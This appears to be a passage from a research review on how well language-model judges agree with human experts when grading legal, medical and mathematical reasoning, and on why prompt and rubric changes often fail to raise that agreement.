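Averages over many analyses were more informative. GPT-5.4 had written its analyses from three prompts. Both the students and the judges rated them highest when the prompt contained an expert's description of the four steps, second highest when the model had worked out the steps from the Court's official guide, and lowest when it had no such guidance.

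The students, however, found the most serious gaps in the last step, on whether the interference was necessary, while the judges graded the step about legitimate aims more harshly under two of the three prompts. Judging necessity often takes practical sense. In one case, the Court accepted restrictions on photocopies sent to Turkish prisoners because staff could not reasonably check large numbers of them for hidden messages. GPT-5.4's analyses had missed this consideration.

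### Professional criteria and what they leave out

Akyürek and colleagues make a cleaner comparison using PRBench, the benchmark of yes-or-no criteria for law and finance. Two experts graded responses by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 tasks, marking each criterion as met or not. Their agreement with each other, measured by kappa, was 0.589. The model judges' average kappa with the two experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Both figures measure agreement with an individual expert on the same criteria, so GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did.

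The experts' own kappa is low for criteria that were supposed to be objective. In a separate check, independent experts had endorsed 93.9% of the criteria as valid, so experts can apparently agree that a criterion is right and still disagree about whether an answer meets it. The results also combine law with finance, and reasoning criteria with others, such as following instructions, so they don't show how well the judges grade legal reasoning.

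Nagl's survey concludes that a task-specific rubric improves judges' agreement with human graders more than anything else. In one study of German exams, adding the sample solution and the grading scheme raised GPT-5's weighted kappa with human graders from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law.

Judges can make large errors even with detailed guidance, though. In a Polish study, a language model graded three model-written rulings from an exam for the country's public-procurement appeals board. It had the examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, but it gave the rulings between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores from 8 to 37. Three rulings are too few to estimate how often judges make errors this large.

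The survey also identifies two requirements of German examination law that no study has tested on model judges. Examiners must not mark a defensible solution as wrong because it differs from the reference, and they must not penalise the same mistake twice. If a student decides an early question wrongly, the examiner has to grade the later steps in light of that decision. A model judge could agree well with experts on ordinary answers and still violate both requirements.

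### Medicine

Some medical rubrics score the parts of clinical reasoning separately. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues, 2026) uses one to grade summary statements, in which medical students condense a patient's case into a few lines. A weak statement might report several episodes of chest pain in two hours. A better one would point towards a diagnosis by describing a 62-year-old man with cardiovascular risk factors and acute chest pressure that radiates to the left arm.

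Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and the much smaller Mistral 7B each graded 122 statements with four different prompts. The table shows the best agreement with the expert scores that any of the 16 combinations of model and prompt achieved. Agreement is measured by AC1 for yes-or-no items. For items scored from 0 to 2, it is measured by AC2, a related statistic that gives partial credit for near misses.

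| Item | What it measures | Scale | Best agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | whether the statement identifies the patient | 0–1 | 0.99 |
| Factual accuracy | whether the facts are right | 0–1 | 0.88 |
| Semantic qualifiers | use of terms such as "acute" or "radiating" | 0–2 | 0.88 |
| Transformation | turning details into medical concepts | 0–2 | 0.81 |
| Narrowing | reducing the range of possible diagnoses | 0–2 | 0.84 |
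| Global rating | overall quality | 0–2 | 0.92 |

These figures overstate the agreement to expect in practice, because they use the best model and prompt for each item, which nobody would know in advance. With the most basic prompt, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement was 0.99 on identifying the patient but only 0.56 on narrowing, 0.41 on transformation and 0.33 on semantic qualifiers. When the prompt also included three graded examples with explanations and an instruction to think step by step, the last three figures rose to between 0.70 and 0.74.

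Stadler and colleagues suggest that models may grade simple, clearly defined features more reliably than reasoning. Most of the results fit this, but the highest agreement on the global rating, the least clearly defined item, was above the highest agreement on factual accuracy. They also note that the distribution of the expert scores could explain some of the differences between items.

Claude Sonnet 4's scores also hardly changed over five runs, but with the basic prompt they matched the expert score exactly only 59% of the time. The study can't show how close this is to the rate at which experts agree with each other, because the two experts had discussed their differences and settled on a single score for each statement.

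Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, assessed reasoning separately from recall of medical knowledge. GPT-4o graded models' answers from 0 to 5 on each dimension by comparing them with an expert-approved reference answer. Four clinicians then graded nine of the answers, all about complex patient cases.

| Dimension | Rank correlation with clinicians | Weighted kappa |
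|---|---|---|
| Understanding the question | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Reasoning | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Knowledge recall | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Avoiding harm | 0.82 | 0.51 |

Reasoning has the lowest correlation, but nine answers are too few to establish a difference. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.60 runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.9. The clinicians' average rating had an ICC of 0.79, which implies about 0.48 for a single clinician. This figure combines all four dimensions, so it doesn't show how much disagreement among clinicians limits the correlation for reasoning alone.

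GPT-4o ranked the answers by safety much as the clinicians did, but scored them 1.22 points safer on average than they did. Its scores rose by an average of 0.73 points without the reference answers.

A model judge can agree closely with physicians when it only has to decide whether an answer meets a well-defined medical criterion. Nagl's survey cites results from HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written criteria. On 34 criteria that physicians had agreed on, GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians was within the range of the physicians' agreement with each other. This is a classification task, and the people who wrote the criteria had already made the harder decision about what a good answer should contain.

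### Mathematics

Maths teachers with a detailed marking scheme can agree almost perfectly, so when a judge disagrees with them, the judge is more likely to be wrong. *RealMath-Eval* tests judges on 224 exam solutions that high-school students wrote to 14 problems on topics such as trigonometry and sequences. For comparison, the researchers had models of varying ability imitate students and write another 224 solutions to the same problems. Human experts graded both sets, and four judges received the problem, the solution and a reference answer with marks for each step.

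The table gives the mean squared error (the average squared difference between the judge's score and the expert's) and the share of solutions on which the two scores differed by at least two points.

| Judge | Squared error, model-written | Squared error, students' | Two or more points out, model-written | Two or more points out, students' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.24 | 2.96 | 12.8% | 28.7% |
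| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 1.42 | 2.67 | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 5.28 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.12 | 7.57 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

All four judges did worse on the students' work, although DeepSeek did almost as badly on the other set. A second human grader marked 50 of the students' solutions without seeing the original scores. The two humans gave the same score 82% of the time, with a squared error of 0.18, and were never two points apart. No judge matched the expert's score on more than 38% of the students' solutions. Disagreement among experts therefore can't explain the judges' errors here, though it might in the human rights study.

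The researchers describe four cases in which Gemini 3 Pro gave far too many points. In one, a student simplifying a trigonometric function wrote 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. All the later work was about the wrong function, and the expert gave the solution 2 points out of 14. Gemini identified the mistake and called it a major error, but gave the solution 11 points because the later steps followed sensibly from it.

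In another case, a student concluded that a sequence was geometric after checking only the first few terms, then left a term out of a sum. Gemini identified both problems but gave 10 points, while the expert gave 5. A third student found the correct area of a triangle without showing how to get the side lengths. Gemini credited the student with the missing algebra and gave full marks, while the expert gave 9 points.

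The researchers chose these cases to illustrate large errors, so the cases don't show how often Gemini scores too generously. The researchers also reviewed all 64 student solutions on which Gemini's score was off by at least two points. The main disagreement was over how severely to penalize a mistake in 26 of them, gaps in the logic in 20, and skipped steps or unusual presentation in 18.

Whether it is an error to give generous credit after a mistake depends on the marking scheme. Gemini judged the later steps on their own terms, which might have been closer to what the rules require in a German law exam. In this case, the experts treated the mistake as invalidating the later parts, and Gemini didn't follow their standard.

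The gap between the two sets of solutions may be partly due to errors introduced when the researchers scanned the students' handwriting and translated it into English, since their checks may have missed some. It is probably not due to one set being much better than the other, because the students' and the models' solutions had similar distributions of scores. In BenGER, by contrast, the judges agreed with the reviewers less on model-written solutions than on human-written ones, although only 15 solutions were model-written.

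### Comparing the three fields

The table below lists the main results. Unless noted otherwise, the judge's figure measures its agreement with the average or consensus score of several experts.

| Field | Dimension | Judge-to-expert agreement | Expert-to-expert agreement | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German law | whole solution | correlation 0.76 (human-written), 0.64 (model-written) | ICC 0.63 for one reviewer | 30 and 15 solutions |
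| Thai law | whole answer | correlation 0.52–0.76 with each examiner | correlation 0.75 between two examiners; average of 0.52 between the third and the others | 15 answers |
| Human rights law | completeness of each step | rank correlation 0.16–0.33 | alpha 0.09 (law students) | 60 analyses |
| Law and finance | yes-or-no criteria of all kinds | kappa 0.54–0.61 with each expert | kappa 0.59 | 101 tasks, two responses each |
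| Medicine, summary statements | transformation | AC2 up to 0.81 | not reported | 122 statements |
| Medicine, summary statements | factual accuracy | AC1 up to 0.88 | not reported | 122 statements |
| Medicine, HIV | reasoning | rank correlation 0.60, weighted kappa 0.53 | ICC 0.79 for the average of four clinicians, all dimensions combined | 9 answers |
| Medicine, HIV | knowledge recall | rank correlation 0.69, weighted kappa 0.65 | as above | 9 answers |
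| Mathematics, students' solutions | total score | same score 26–38% of the time, with one expert score | same score 82% of the time | 224 solutions (50 for the experts) |
| Mathematics, model-written solutions | total score | same score 37–68% of the time, with one expert score | not reported | 224 solutions |

The figures in a column can't be used to rank the fields. A correlation can be high even when a judge is consistently too lenient, the share of identical scores depends on how many scores are possible, and AC1 and AC2 tend to be higher than kappa on the same data. An AC2 of 0.81 in medicine therefore doesn't show better grading than a kappa of 0.60 in law.

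Comparisons within a row are safer when both figures use the same statistic and refer to individual graders, as they do in three rows. In law and finance, the better judges agreed with an expert as well as a second expert did. In the Thai exam, the judges' correlations with the examiners were in the same range as the examiners' correlations with each other. In mathematics, the judges' agreement on students' solutions was far lower than the second human grader's.

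The figures in the German and human rights rows need to be converted as described earlier. After conversion, the judges perform about as well as a single grader or better, except on BenGER's model-written solutions. In the medical rows, dimensions or judges can be compared only within the same study, and the HIV sample is too small even for that.

Judges thus come closest to matching experts in law, where experts often disagree, and fall furthest behind in mathematics, where experts nearly always agree. Matching a second expert is much easier when experts disagree, so the difference doesn't mean that judges understand legal arguments better than school mathematics.

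## Why do judges agree with experts less on some dimensions than on others?

If a judge has a kappa of 0.7 on clarity and 0.3 on causal reasoning, it may be bad at grading causal reasoning, or the experts may disagree with each other on that dimension. Low agreement on a dimension has at least five possible causes, and several can operate at once. They call for different remedies, so each needs a test that distinguishes it from the others.

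### Experts disagree, or would accept more than one score

Disagreement among experts lowers the highest agreement a judge can reach with them, but scores can overstate that disagreement, because an expert may find two scores reasonable and have to pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, attribute this indeterminacy to missing context and vague definitions of the quality being graded. The experts who divided the same critique's merits differently between strength and centrality had a similar problem.

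Suppose that on 40 of 100 answers, both pass and fail are reasonable. If the experts resolve their doubts by failing those answers and the judge by passing them, exact agreement can't exceed 60%, even though each side would have accepted the other's verdict. We can't detect this from the scores alone, because an even split among experts could mean that half are sure of a pass and half of a fail, or that all of them are torn. Guerdan and colleagues prove that single choices aren't enough to distinguish such cases unless the instructions cover what to do when two ratings seem right, for example by adding a "maybe" option.

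Assessing judges by their agreement with single ratings, as is usual, can lead researchers to pick the wrong judge. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges chosen this way performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using every rating that people considered reasonable. In an earlier analysis of eight models, Mistral Small was the second worst judge of toxicity when assessed against single ratings, but the best when assessed against all reasonable ratings. The tasks covered qualities such as toxicity, relevance and factuality, so the size of the effect for reasoning is unknown.

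Experts can disagree even on yes-or-no criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a model's response met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, which corresponds to a kappa of just under 0.4. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, so correcting for harsh and lenient graders would do little to reduce the disagreement.

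The criterion explained another 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to noise in how physicians judge particular cases, but their model doesn't separate this noise from real differences in quality between the responses. The disagreement rate implies that roughly 58 of those 82 points come from disagreement and the rest from real differences.

Differences between criteria explained only 4% to 7% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed. For a yes-or-no outcome, even 4% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points in the disagreement rate across criteria, so one criterion could easily have twice as much disagreement as another.

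Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the medical question was uncertain and 13.2% where neither applied. So experts don't necessarily disagree more when they grade answers to hard questions. Still, these categories explained only about 3% of the variance in disagreement. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently, but the data can't show this because no physician graded the same case twice. In an older study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who looked at an atypical breast biopsy a second time repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

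Giving experts a reference answer may not help much. In *Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery*, Leon, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked five surgeons to mark five models' answers to 15 difficult cases on ten yes-or-no questions. The surgeons' kappa was 0.08 before they saw reference answers by other surgeons and 0.13 afterward. With a kappa of 0.13, the ceiling calculation described earlier implies that even a perfect judge would correlate at only about 0.36 with one of these surgeons and about 0.65 with the average of all five. However, the surgeons changed only 10% of their marks; revising was optional, and the instructions told them to keep their own clinical judgment. The experts who rated philosophical arguments came to agree much more closely, but they spent seven to eight hours discussing their disagreements.

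Researchers can test for this cause by asking the experts and the judge to mark every score they would accept. If the judge's usual score mostly falls within the range the experts accept, much of the apparent disagreement comes from having to choose a single score. If the experts' ranges don't overlap with one another, the experts are applying different standards. The ranges have to be fairly narrow, because a range that covers every score from 0 to 4 overlaps with any other.

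### The judge can't solve the problem

A judge that can't work out how to record a lease in a company's accounts will have trouble grading whether an answer's treatment of the lease is correct. It may accept whatever looks competent, or reject a correct answer because it differs from the judge's own wrong answer. This affects grades for soundness of analysis more than grades for clarity, because a reader can often tell that a text is clear without knowing whether it is right.

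Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested judges on 160 finance questions written by professionals and 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Three experts marked each of 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect, and the researchers dropped the 14% without a clear consensus, so expert disagreement can explain little of the result. Five judges chose between a correct and an incorrect response to the same question. They also answered the questions themselves, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge could solve from those it couldn't. The table shows the judges' agreement with the experts, measured by kappa.

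| Judge | Solved, no reference | Solved, expert reference | Failed, no reference | Failed, own answer as reference | Failed, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

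Without a reference answer, every judge was much worse at grading questions it had itself answered incorrectly. Providing an expert's answer removed most of the gap, so the judges probably graded these questions poorly because they lacked a correct answer to compare against, rather than because the questions were harder to grade. With an expert's answer, the small Qwen model graded the questions it had failed better than GPT-4o graded its own failed questions without one.

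The reference has to be correct. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 references MT-Bench supplies for its maths and reasoning questions contained a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. In a separate comparison on questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' kappa was 0.46 without a reference, 0.69 with an expert's and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Kappa was 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had checked, so an expert doesn't have to write the reference from scratch.

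These judges are old, and current ones would solve more of the questions. But they would have the same problem with harder questions, including many that organisations most want help grading. Knowing the answer also isn't always enough, because the judges in RealMath-Eval had reference solutions and still gave flawed student work far too many points.

Having the judge answer each question before it sees the answers it will grade can show whether it lacks the knowledge to grade them. Missing knowledge is the probable cause of disagreement if the judge's kappa with experts is low mainly on the questions it gets wrong, and if giving it a correct reference answer raises kappa on those questions. For open questions about causes or policy, which may have no single right answer, the judge can instead list the considerations a good answer should cover, and experts can check the list.

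### The judge overlooks omissions and subtle errors

A judge may miss an omission even if it can list what a good answer contains, because an omission, unlike a false statement, gives it no specific words to check. This is especially likely on reasoning dimensions, where experts often take off marks when an answer leaves out an alternative cause or doesn't address an objection.

The clearest evidence comes from medical record-keeping. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges that compare a doctor's consultation with a model-written note about it. They made flawed copies of complete notes, removing one fact in 293 copies and adding or altering one in 202. They then measured how often a judge scored the flawed copy below the complete note, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.50.

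Eight versions of the judge, which differed in their instructions, scoring format and number of runs, scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. In normal use, a judge has only one note to grade. The version that did best on omissions in the paired test flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, so it is nearly useless for finding omissions. It detected critical omissions somewhat better than minor ones, but performed close to chance when the missing fact still appeared under another heading.

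If judges miss omissions because there is nothing to check, giving them something to check should help. Fox and colleagues had models list the facts in the consultation, then look for each one in the note. One version, which checked each fact separately, caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another, which did everything in a single call, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. This supports the explanation, although both versions missed most of the notes with omissions.

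The eight judges ran with reasoning switched off, which may have lowered their scores. A Gemini judge whose reasoning couldn't be switched off still scored about 0.95 on added or altered facts but only 0.55 to 0.68 on omissions. Physicians may not have the same weakness with omissions. In an earlier study of AI-drafted messages to patients, they caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they missed most of both.

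Judges also miss errors in the text. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on records of AI agents doing research, which include the agents' reasoning, searches and final reports. A model inserted one failure into a copy of each record, such as a shallow analysis or a claim that the evidence didn't support, and two annotators checked that it was there. A judge succeeded if it gave the original a strictly higher score than the flawed copy.

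The best judge, GPT-OSS-120B, detected 45.7% of the 140 reasoning failures, while GPT-5.4 detected 37.1% and Claude Opus 4.7 19.3%. Ties counted as misses, so these figures don't mean that the judges did worse than guessing. Qwen3 32B detected none, almost certainly because it gave both versions the same score. A judge with a coarse scale can fail this test even if it would notice the flaw when asked about it directly.

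Rubrics helped the judges more with final reports than with the agents' reasoning and searches. When Gemini 3.1 Pro scored several dimensions instead of giving one overall score, it detected 32.5% of the failures in reports, up from 12.5%. On the reasoning failures, the same change raised GPT-5.4's detection rate from 22.9% to 37.1% but barely affected Gemini's (25.0% and 24.1%). Part of the improvement may come from fewer ties, since an average of several scores can take more values than a single score. Asking judges to reason step by step before scoring increased the benefit of rubrics mainly for stronger judges grading final reports, and had mixed effects elsewhere.

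Splitting up the text helped more consistently. With rubrics, judging individual steps instead of the whole record raised detection from 37.1% to 55.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 24.1% to 55.4% for Gemini. But shallow reflection and drifting off topic were easier to notice in the full record. Grading a causal argument involves the same trade-off, because an overclaim may be in a single sentence, while a missing comparison is only noticeable when reading the whole argument.

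Judges are particularly likely to miss small changes in certainty. In the test of overreaching claims described earlier, Chen and colleagues found that judges changed their verdict after 38% of edits that made a claim broader but 26% of those that made it more certain. All seven judges responded less often to the edits that increased certainty. Even the most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of the edits overall.

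Researchers can test for this cause by removing a necessary point from some copies of good answers and adding an obvious error of similar importance to others. A judge that catches the errors but not the omissions has this problem, and the evidence is stronger if the judge could list the necessary points when it answered the question itself. Giving the judge a reference answer is a less precise test, because the reference both supplies knowledge the judge may lack and serves as a checklist, so an improvement could come from either.

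### Scores on separate dimensions merge

A judge may form one general impression of an answer and base its scores for several qualities on that impression. Chehbouni and colleagues call this poor discriminant validity, meaning that scores for supposedly different qualities don't measure different things.

A judge that merges dimensions can agree well with experts on one and poorly on another. Suppose a judge's clarity scores correlate with the experts' at 0.8, and the experts' own scores for clarity and causal reasoning correlate at 0.3. If the judge repeats its clarity score for causal reasoning, and its errors on clarity are unrelated to the experts' causal reasoning scores, its correlation with the experts on causal reasoning will be 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

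In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges merge dimensions in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark based on 500 difficult user queries. Four judges compared models' answers with a baseline on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. For most pairs of dimensions, the rank correlation between the scores was above 0.93. Giving all the scores in one reply doesn't fully explain this, because asking about each dimension separately changed the scores a lot but left the ranking of the models intact.

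A stronger model may well write answers that are more correct, more complete and better styled, so high correlations between judges' scores on these dimensions don't prove that the judges merged them. The correlations would show merging only if they were higher than those between accurate expert scores for the same answers. Random errors by individual experts lower the correlations in their scores, so averaging the scores of several experts gives a fairer comparison.

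A single impression also can't explain everything Feuer and colleagues found. If one impression determined every score, the five scores should predict the overall verdict well. They explained about 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, but only about 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B in one test with its reasoning switched off. DeepSeek's verdicts in that test must have depended largely on noise or on something outside the rubric. Both judges are also older or smaller models. When Claude Opus 4 overrated the failed critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument, it still matched the experts on clarity and centrality, so a serious error on one dimension doesn't necessarily spread to all of them.

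Experiments with edited answers show more reliably than correlations whether a judge is merging two dimensions, such as causal reasoning and clarity. If an edit removes a reasoning step but leaves the text equally easy to read, the causal-reasoning score should fall and the clarity score should stay the same. If both fall, the judge is merging the two dimensions. Researchers can also check whether the judge's causal-reasoning scores correlate more strongly with the experts' clarity scores than with the experts' causal-reasoning scores.

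### The judge responds to style

Fluent, confident prose can raise a judge's score for reasoning even when the argument is bad. Feuer et al. found in *Style Outweighs Substance* that judges prioritized style over factuality and safety. *ValueBlindBench* (2026), which concerns investment analyses, cites earlier evidence that judges reward longer explanations, confident phrasing and text that imitates the rubric, whether or not the underlying judgment is sound.

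A judge that rewards style could still agree well with people on overall preferences if people reward style too. Chen and colleagues wrote a program that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, to predict human votes from MT-Bench. It correctly predicted 67.4% of the votes they tested, compared with 50% for guessing. Experts who grade only the causal reasoning are supposed to ignore those features, so a judge that relies on them should agree with the experts less on that dimension.

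Style isn't always the problem, though, since the judges in that study rarely changed their verdict after surface edits. But the edits changed only single sentences, and polish throughout an essay could sway a judge more.

The study also couldn't settle whether length affects judges. The researchers had planned to test two kinds of padding, but the annotators disagreed too often about whether the padding left the claim's meaning unchanged. In an early batch, phrases such as "as is well known" had added a claim. Testing for style is generally difficult in this way, because confident wording can be part of the style on one dimension and an error on another.

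To test whether style affects a judge's causal-reasoning scores, researchers can rewrite weak answers in polished prose and strong ones as plain notes, without adding or removing any claims or qualifications. For the test to be fair, experts need to confirm that the reasoning hasn't changed. If the judge's scores then change and the experts' don't, style is affecting the judge.

### Diagnosing a low kappa on the speed-limit question

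Suppose a judge's weighted kappa with the experts is 0.3 on causal reasoning, measured on 200 answers to 20 questions like the one about the speed limit. Before looking for a deeper cause, the researchers should check that the answers have a reasonable spread of scores and that the judge gives similar scores when rerun. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, judges on a fairly random setting flipped 13.6% of their verdicts on average. The least stable 28% of questions needed at least 15 runs for a dependable verdict.

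The next step is to check how well the experts agree with each other. If their weighted kappa is also about 0.3, the judge may be no worse than another expert. The rubric could be partly responsible for the low agreement. The terse answer says that fuel prices rose, "so people probably drove less". One expert might give this the point for considering another cause, while another might want an estimate of the effect. If both would accept either 2 or 3 for the whole answer, a 2 from the judge is not a mistake.

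Suppose instead that the experts agree well, with a kappa of 0.7. The researchers can ask the judge whether the lower limit caused the fall in accidents, without showing it anyone's answer. A good response would consider fuel prices and use the neighbouring city as a comparison. If the judge can't do this, and its kappa on such questions rises when it is given an expert's analysis, it probably lacks the necessary knowledge.

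If the judge answers well, the researchers can edit the terse answer, which scored 3 out of 4, and see whether the judge's score changes as it should.

| Edit to the terse answer | Correct score | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Change the ending to "which proves that the new limit prevented 20 accidents" | 2 | an obvious overclaim |
| Change "may explain" to "explains" | 2 | a subtle overclaim |
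| Delete the last two sentences, which make the comparison with the neighbouring city | 2 | an omission |
| Rewrite it in polished prose with exactly the same points | 3 | style |

A judge that lowers its score only for the obvious overclaim is overlooking omissions and subtle errors. If it gives the polished version a 4, it may be rewarding style directly, or it may have merged clarity with causal reasoning. The clarity scores help distinguish these explanations. Deleting the comparison makes the answer shorter but no harder to read, so its clarity score should stay the same. If that score falls along with the causal reasoning score, the judge has merged the two dimensions. Otherwise, it is more likely to be rewarding style directly.

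Testing one answer isn't enough, because a judge can change its score by chance. The researchers would make the same kinds of edits to answers to all 20 questions and have experts confirm the correct scores. Suppose the judge lowers its score for 85% of the obvious overclaims but only 25% of the omissions, and polishing makes no difference. Missed omissions would then be the most likely cause of its disagreement with experts.

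The researchers still have to check whether this explains the low kappa, because the planted omissions may not resemble the judge's errors on real answers. They could ask the judge a separate question about each rubric point, such as whether the answer compares the city with somewhere that kept its old limit, and then recalculate kappa on the original 200 answers. If kappa stays near 0.3, the judge does overlook omissions, but something else causes most of its disagreement with the experts.

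## Why do prompt changes often fail to raise agreement?

When a judge disagrees with experts, people usually rewrite its prompt. The prompt includes the rubric and everything else the judge receives along with the answer, such as worked examples, instructions on how to reason and the format of the score. Rewriting it is easy, and researchers have tested changes to each of these parts. A few changes raised agreement greatly, many made no detectable difference, and some made a usable judge useless.

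### More elaborate rubrics

Dev and colleagues, who work at the research organisation RAND, compared a plain prompt with four more elaborate methods. The plain prompt contained the experts' own rubric and asked for a score. The alternatives were:

- a longer rubric that a model had rewritten, with an expert persona and rules for difficult cases
- a list of required items, which the judge checked one at a time in separate calls
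- a tree of sub-criteria that a model had derived from the rubric, with weights that an algorithm chose
- a prompt from DSPy, a program that searches for instructions and examples that reduce the judge's error

Their main finding is that the plain rubric cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to two weaker judges, GPT-4.1 nano and an older grading model called Prometheus. Both baselines also received the plain rubric, so the figure compares judges, not prompts.

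The effect of the prompt is visible only when the judge stays the same. The table shows the average gap between the judge's score and the human score, as a share of the scale. Each figure is an average over five judges: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the mini version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Dataset | Plain rubric | Rewritten rubric | Separate items | Weighted sub-criteria | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
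| Argumentative school essays | 12.9% | 13.5% | – | 15.6% | 25.8% |
| Chatbot replies to harmful requests | 11.9% | 45.4% | – | 25.7% | 20.5% |
| Biology answers | 16.8% | 18.2% | 14.6% | – | 21.5% |
| AI agents' attempts to order DNA | 5.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | – | 19.0% |

The plain rubric did best on three of the four datasets. On the 235 school essays, which come closest to a test of grading reasoning, the rewritten rubric made almost no difference.

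Some of the largest errors look like malfunctions. With the DSPy prompt, four of the five judges had the same 18.8% error on the DNA task. With the rewritten rubric, four had an error of 43.6% or 43.7% on the harmful requests. Different models would rarely match this closely unless they gave nearly every answer the same score. The elaborate prompts may therefore have stopped the judges from grading properly on these tasks, so these results are weak evidence about whether a longer rubric that worked as intended would help.

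### Splitting the rubric into separate questions

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, changed fewer things at a time. Two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, graded student essays on dimensions such as organisation and word choice, and answered yes-or-no questions about whether a model's output had followed its instructions. The judges received either all the criteria in one call, each criterion in a separate call, or each in a separate call with extra context and three examples (good, middling and bad). The table shows Kendall's tau between the judges' scores and the human scores. The essay figures are averages over 13 sets of dimension scores.

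| Judge and task | One call | Separate calls | Separate calls, context and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, essays | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Llama, essays | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, instructions | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Llama, instructions | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

On the essays, the examples and context helped GPT-4o, while using a separate call for each question helped Llama. On the instructions, separate calls made a very large difference for both models. When the judges answered all the questions in one call, they leaned heavily towards "yes". Huynh and colleagues suspect that an early impression of the text influenced their later answers. The examples added little on this task, perhaps because they came from other instructions with different questions.

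Splitting a rubric did not reliably beat asking for one overall score. On the instructions, GPT-4o's overall score had a tau of 0.54 before any examples were added, higher than its result with separate questions. On the essays, GPT-4o did better on most separate dimensions than on the overall score for only one of the three writing tasks. That task had the most complicated overall rubric, so splitting may help mainly when the judge must weigh many things at once. These comparisons are rough because the researchers compared GPT-4o's overall scores with human overall scores, but its dimension scores with human dimension scores.

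RAND's results on decomposition look worse than those of Huynh and colleagues, but the two studies tested different things. Huynh and colleagues used dimensions that people had written and scored, and checked each one separately. In the RAND study, a model invented the sub-criteria, an algorithm weighted them, and the researchers compared the total with experts' grades for the whole answer. An expert who grades an answer as a whole doesn't add up weighted parts, so a wrong weight or a missing sub-criterion pulls the total away from the expert's grade even if the judge scores every part correctly. The studies also used different measures, error and tau, and uniform harshness raises a judge's error without changing its tau.

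Of the methods RAND tested, the list of items was the most similar to separate calls. On the biology answers, for which the experts had also used such a list, it reduced the error of the three weaker judges, most of all Claude 3.5 Haiku (from 26.3% to 15.5%), and slightly increased the error of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be chance. The pattern would make sense if weaker models have more trouble tracking many criteria at once.

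### Clarifying the clauses that judges disagree about

If several judges read the same rubric and disagree, the rubric may be ambiguous. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether fixing the ambiguous parts brings judges closer to people. Their procedure needs no human scores:

1. A model splits each rubric into clauses, and five judges mark each clause as passed or failed on a fifth of the material.
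2. A program selects the clauses that the judges disagree about most, up to half of the clauses for each dimension and never more than five.
3. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrites each selected clause once, after seeing the disputed answers and the judges' reasons. Where possible, it also receives examples that all five judges passed or failed.

Almost any edit that adds examples might help, so Han and Kim included a control in which the same model edited the same number of clauses (23), chosen at random from those the program had not selected. The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They answered 129,770 requests in total. Han and Kim had fixed their hypotheses and tests beforehand.

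The table shows how the scores changed when the edited rubric replaced the original, with 95% confidence intervals. Agreement with people is measured by Kendall's tau for the summaries, Spearman's correlation for the dialogues, and an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to both verdicts for the medical conversations.

| Dataset | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
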